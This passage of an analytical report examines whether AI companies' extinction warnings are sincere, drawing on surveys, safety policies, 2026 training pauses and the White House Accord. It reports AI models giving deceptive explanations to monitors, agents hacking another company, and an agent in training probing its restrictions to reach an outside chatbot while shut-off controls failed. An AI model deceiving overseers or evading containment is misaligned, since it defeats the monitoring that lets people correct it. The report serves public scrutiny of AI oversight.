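Private messages are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. Tom's Hardware quotes the email in which Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", had decided that it almost certainly wasn't, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He also promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But the email was itself a pitch to a rich man who had already said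 publicly that AI frightened him.

The later messages are harder to explain that way. In 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They then objected on the same grounds to Musk's own bid for control of OpenAI. People in a private quarrel over power had little reason to pretend to one another that AI was dangerous. But in these messages they feared mainly that the wrong person would control AI, and much less that it would kill everyone.

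Employees say that executives understate the danger, whereas the charge that the warnings are marketing predicts that they would exaggerate it. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear privately, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. On 24 November Axios reported on the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people who knew about it. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal models were reportedly giving deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Several thought that top executives had lost touch with the risks, according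 to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026).

Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Their accounts show that some insiders are privately frightened, but not how many. They don't seem to have spoken for money. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in early trading on the day of the report. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall, but an employee who owned shares had no financial reason to tell a reporter that the company could not control its models.

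Some insiders also give warnings that are too dire to be good marketing. Buyers may be impressed to hear that a product is powerful, but hardly to hear that it will probably kill them within a few years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several insiders' estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

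Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats these agreements as a sign that OpenAI wanted to restrict talk of every kind of harm, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use existential risk as a distraction. A critic can answer that a company may want to issue its own warnings while silencing other people's.

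People with no AI company to promote are worried too. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canadian members of parliament in March that it was unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control. Nate Soares has a book to sell, but in it he argues that nobody should build the technology at all.

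Other independent experts disagree with them. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that extinction claims can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a second doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a working pathogen. Both argue that the warnings are mistaken or empty, but neither argument is a reason to doubt Hinton's sincerity.

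Most leaders of the largest technology companies, with Musk the main exception, have dismissed alarm about AI, which would be surprising if alarm helped sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". The Associated Press reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that competing AI companies all need, agreed with Trump in September that there had been too much alarmism.

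A critic can reply that warnings help only some AI businesses. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, whereas Anthropic has built its reputation on caution. The critic can then maintain the charge against Anthropic, but must give up the broader claim that the technology industry sells AI by talking about extinction.

Altman's record fits the charge of insincerity better than anyone else's. He warned of extinction in 2015, when he needed allies. In 2023, with a successful product, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he published in 2024 about AI's future did not mention extinction. In September 2026, with a stock market listing expected, he was warning again. But two months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, which would have given him reason to warn even without a listing.

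### Why a sincere warning can be good for business

The evidence makes it unlikely that the warnings are invented. Business interests may still play a part in them, because the belief that AI could soon outthink humanity is a reason both to fear AI and to invest in it. Someone who holds this belief is more likely than most people to start an AI company, and they can pitch it to investors without saying anything they think is false.

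The same person can also want both safety and money. In September 2017, when Brockman was writing to Musk about the danger of dictatorship, he asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted from the notes when she sent the case to trial. OpenAI replied that Musk had cherry-picked snippets that meant something very different in context. Even at face value, the question shows only that Brockman hoped to be rich, and he could have hoped for that while sincerely worrying about dictatorship.

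In a company, the person who holds a belief is often not the one who decides how to use it. A researcher may write an alarming report because the results frightened him, and a manager may publish it when it most helps the company. Rushkoff called the 2023 statement a bluff but ended by saying of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." The New Republic also stopped short of plainly alleging hypocrisy, arguing that investors, competitors and departing staff would prevent the companies from stopping even if their leaders wanted to.

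Daniel Kokotajlo takes the danger seriously but distrusts the companies' talk about it. He left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns like Coxon's and advised Coxon before his resignation. He told the Associated Press that the companies' statements were a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" that had built up for action on AI. He thinks the public should believe the warnings but be suspicious of the companies' proposed responses.

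Self-interest probably affects which remedies an AI executive finds convincing more than whether he believes in the danger. The New Republic complained that Amodei's proposals in January, such as transparency laws, more research and progressive taxation, were too mild for someone who expected AI to be able to destabilise civilisation within a year or two. That objection was fair at the time, but it is weaker since he called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A skeptic could still fairly point out that he wants to keep building.

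### What AI researchers believe

Surveys can show whether the fear extends beyond the people who profit from AI. The most cited one is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. It asked roughly half of the respondents how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and drastic loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

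AI Impacts asked the rest of the sample two other versions of the question, and the median answers were 5% and 10%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, found that, depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who already worried about AI might have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that such a bias did not produce the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The organisation still calls the answers rough estimates, and most people have no practice distinguishing a 5% chance from a 0.5%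 one. The survey is good evidence that many ordinary researchers in 2023 did not regard extinction as absurd, but it is a poor measure of the risk itself or of what researchers think after three more years of rapid progress.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at one large AI conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field did not report a median probability of extinction. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These answers are compatible, since a risk can deserve attention and still be exaggerated.

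Field found that the answers clustered around two views, one that AI is a tool people can always switch off, and the other that an advanced AI system would be an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who held the first view tended to know less about AI safety research. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

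Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but his data give this only limited support. Knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would also seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and it did not clearly change their minds. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the text should have had a larger effect.

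In his survey, respondents from industry agreed more strongly than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. One would expect the opposite if the industry were spreading alarm as marketing. But the industry group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow and rapid progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. These forecasts predate the July incident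 and the autumn's advances, and the slow scenario now looks like the less likely of the two. According to Axios, an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

In October the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey but reports that more than half wanted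 to slow or stop that development.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agree |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
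| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI a major risk within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |

These results don't form a trend, because each survey asked a different question of different people. The choice of people can matter most. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the movement to reduce existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, who answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the speakers began. A high figure from people who chose to attend such an event is weak evidence about the views of researchers in general.

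The surveys are better evidence that the warners are sincere than that their probability estimates are right. Serious concern is common among researchers who have no shares to sell and did not expect publicity for their answers. But Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is more pessimistic than the median in any of the broad surveys that collected probability estimates.

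### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

A warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still do harm by drawing attention away from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of Nature urged people in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. DAIR wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, replied that attending only to present harms would be reckless, and so would ignoring them.

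*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the complaint into steps. For example, talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, and the hype is supposed to distract people from harms AI causes today. Each step could be wrong. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Hype might also draw attention to AI's present faults. The paper does concede that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

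Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants in all. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

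In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as intended. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if the distraction theory were right. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though a small effect on some measures remains possible.

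Their design also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislator who spends a month on one bill can't spend it on another. The participants also read only five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

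Evidence on whether the warnings distract from present harms is patchy and mostly dates from 2023, when the statement on extinction risk from AI should have had its greatest effect. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, better fits the critics' claim of distraction. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international processes were already dealing with present harms.

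A UK House of Lords committee called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee evidently thought such fears could distract policymakers, though it had not been distracted itself.

Some grants to groups that work on present harms grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. Ford's annual funding for DAIR rose by about two-thirds. These increases are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction deprived such groups of money, at least at first. But the groups might have received more without that talk, because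 ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI.

A trade-off between covering extinction warnings and covering present harms seems most likely in the news, because a front page has limited space. Yet the Associated Press reporter who covered the executives' warnings in September also used the occasion to discuss military AI, surveillance and data centres. One article can't settle the matter, but it shows that a story about extinction can give a reporter the chance to cover other complaints about AI.

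Extinction may also be a poor subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to communicate about AI, found that warnings of existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Such warnings are therefore a poor way to distract people from other worries. A cynic could argue from the same finding that a company would prefer the public to discuss the danger least likely to move people to act. But Coxon's post, which drew a huge audience and set off weeks of political argument, suggests that by 2026 a company could no longer count on the public not to act on that danger.

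Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. Critics list the recent hacking incidents among the present problems that companies would rather not discuss, but many of the people who warn of catastrophe cite the same incidents as evidence, and the experts who wrote in October asked for rules to prevent more of them. A rule on containing AI agents would address both groups' concerns. Shoker's example of military AI supports the critics better, because a company could slow work on its next model without changing how armies use the one they already have.

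## Have the companies kept their promises of restraint?

A company that sincerely fears its own technology should sometimes be willing to lose time or money because of that fear. Since 2023, the frontier companies have made this fairly easy to check by publishing in advance when they would hold a model back. No law obliges them to keep these voluntary commitments. In 2026, AI models became capable enough to test some of them.

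### How a safety policy works

A company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. It promises to add particular safeguards to any model that reaches the threshold, or to stop work until those safeguards exist. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

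Fixing the thresholds early makes sense because people find it easier to agree to stop before there is a finished model with customers waiting for it. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. It can therefore escape a promise without breaking it, by withdrawing the promise before it applies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

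The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, ranked models by "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

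The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the details changed over the next two years. In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. But it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more tests, not automatically stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. Two months later it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that stage came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one.

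Anthropic had a sensible reason for each change, and the lapses it admitted were small. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but a company that judges its own compliance will often conclude that the rule was at fault.

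On 24 February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

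Anthropic justifies this with the race defence, which is now company policy. It argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Yet it concedes in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected a reckless competitor to force such a choice on it. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

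Anthropic replaced the promise with conditional ones about models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, it also promises to delay as needed to match their safety.

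These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic is then free to continue, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the commitments. A close race is the most likely case and the one that frightens people most. The promise to match careful competitors could still help build the trust that moderately worried companies needed in the two-company game described earlier. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which companies that keep their research secret are unlikely to provide.

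Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had four researchers at the company for 11 weeks. On 5 November they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. That sounds close to Anthropic's definition, but METR based its estimate on scores in well-specified tests, and Anthropic's definition covers capabilities as a whole. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

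People who had relied on the old promise disagree about how bad its withdrawal was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never suggested in conversation that the policy depended on other companies adopting a similar one. Anthropic writes that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". However, a footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for saying so openly rather than silently breaking them later.

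Anthropic had always described the policy as a document it would revise, and its published record shows no case of it training a model in violation of the promise. So Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. That distinction means little to anyone who joined or trusted the company because of the promise, since a promise to stop matters only when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

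### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. Under that policy, it would release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those it rated high or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these ratings in April 2025. A model with "High" capability now needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

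The 2025 revision also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These are reasonable conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the new structure to the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

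Since February 2026, OpenAI's clause has been stricter on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI is bound unless a competitor misbehaves, while Anthropic may continue unless it is clearly ahead or all its close competitors behave well.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest threshold in its framework, in Astra, a model it was developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and whether security controls that OpenAI was still writing count as specified safeguards. A strict reader would say that OpenAI should have stopped everything first. But the framework did lead OpenAI to disclose the result at once and stop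 some of the work.

### Scores for compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well companies kept an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined later. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers before release, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

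Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded directly from the text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

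Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This is one of the more important commitments for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

The study measured disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on its commitments. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed a company's behaviour. They did establish that nobody had set up a way to check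 whether the companies kept their promises, including the White House, which had obtained them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their practices as well as their promises. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts used 35 indicators in six areas to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five got a D or lower. No company got above a D on existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose what to measure, so companies may reasonably suspect that it grades harshly. But its low grade for plans agrees with what Hubinger says about his own employer. The grades also predate 2026, when the companies began to drop promises about more than paperwork.

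### What the companies gave up in 2026

| Act of restraint | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | A successor came out in November |
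| Anthropic's training delay, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout. OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's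 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI published rules in August for responding to alerts, and its safeguards failed within weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that on 20 September, an agent in training had to find obscure information without access to the internet. When its searches failed, it probed its restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. OpenAI's automatic shut-off did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. The August rules expect staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff took five times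 as long as the rules allow.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, not just the run in question, until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. Its argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and both assumptions had failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported the decision on 26 September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, which also reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Pausing was the right response to the failure, though a better safety policy would have prevented it.

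Days later OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because the model was finished and had a release date, and no accident involving it forced the decision. The commercial loss was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

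Anthropic acted later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of its next model would start in January instead of November, and wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to security and alignment work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so that a model cannot immediately help to build its successor.

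The six-week training delay looks larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. Amodei called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By his figures, the delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

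These judgements are compatible. The delay can use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly slowing the field, because Anthropic's competitors and its own smaller-scale research carry on. This supports the companies' argument that one of them can achieve little by slowing down alone. The forecasters' estimate also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. If 100 engineers make a model much harder to steal, the public is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive in the same week they would have anyway. But the delay is much smaller than the slowdown Amodei asks governments to arrange, since two or three days is less than 1% of the extra year or two he hoped for.

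These acts are evidence against the charge that the companies never sacrifice anything for their warnings. They do not show that the companies would make a much larger sacrifice, because each delay was short and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI also had reasons to stop whether or not its executives fear extinction, since agents that break into other people's computers expose it to lawsuits and embarrassment.

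### What outsiders and insiders found

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise of more openness. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Its policy requires an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. Reviewers may publish criticism if they do not disclose confidential information.

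On 20 October 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

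This matters more than an ordinary bad review because a reassurance based on models' limited capabilities no longer holds once the models improve, and two weeks later METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In Anthropic's favour, it showed METR the unflattering examples, and METR was free to say so publicly. Anthropic has also kept its September promise to admit embedded evaluators. Mother Jones reports that it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, though that access remains at the company's discretion, and people separately dispute how independent such evaluators can be.

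On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

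Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company that lets in outside evaluators needs rules about confidential material, and an employee can break them with good motives. But if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of candour that makes voluntary policies believable, because outsiders can learn that a company has ignored its own thresholds only if someone inside tells them. The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was within its rights.

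Five weeks later, OpenAI gave METR official access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors and sets out protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees. Formal channels should make it clearer what staff may tell an assessor, but they do not settle whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly.

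### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the two-page document that Donald Trump signed in September with executives from Nvidia and five frontier companies. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord does not deal only with AI that surpasses humans. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

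1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
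4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers address a weakness in the companies' own policies, which often let the people who build a model judge whether it is safe. An outside auditor might have noticed before September that OpenAI's automatic shut-off did not work. The clause about breaking into other systems was also timely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents over the summer.

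However, the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, which the companies are to work out in regular meetings. Two signatories could therefore both claim to comply after very different audits.

Drawing on the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises define compliance precisely, fit each signatory's business and let the public verify the results. The accord's drafters followed this advice only in part. The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company must check what. But it sets the same requirements for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that train frontier models, and reports go no further than the company's own board. If a board committee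 knew that a model had failed an audit and released the model anyway, the public might never find out, and the accord would give the government no power to stop the release. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

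## Have the companies supported the laws they call for?

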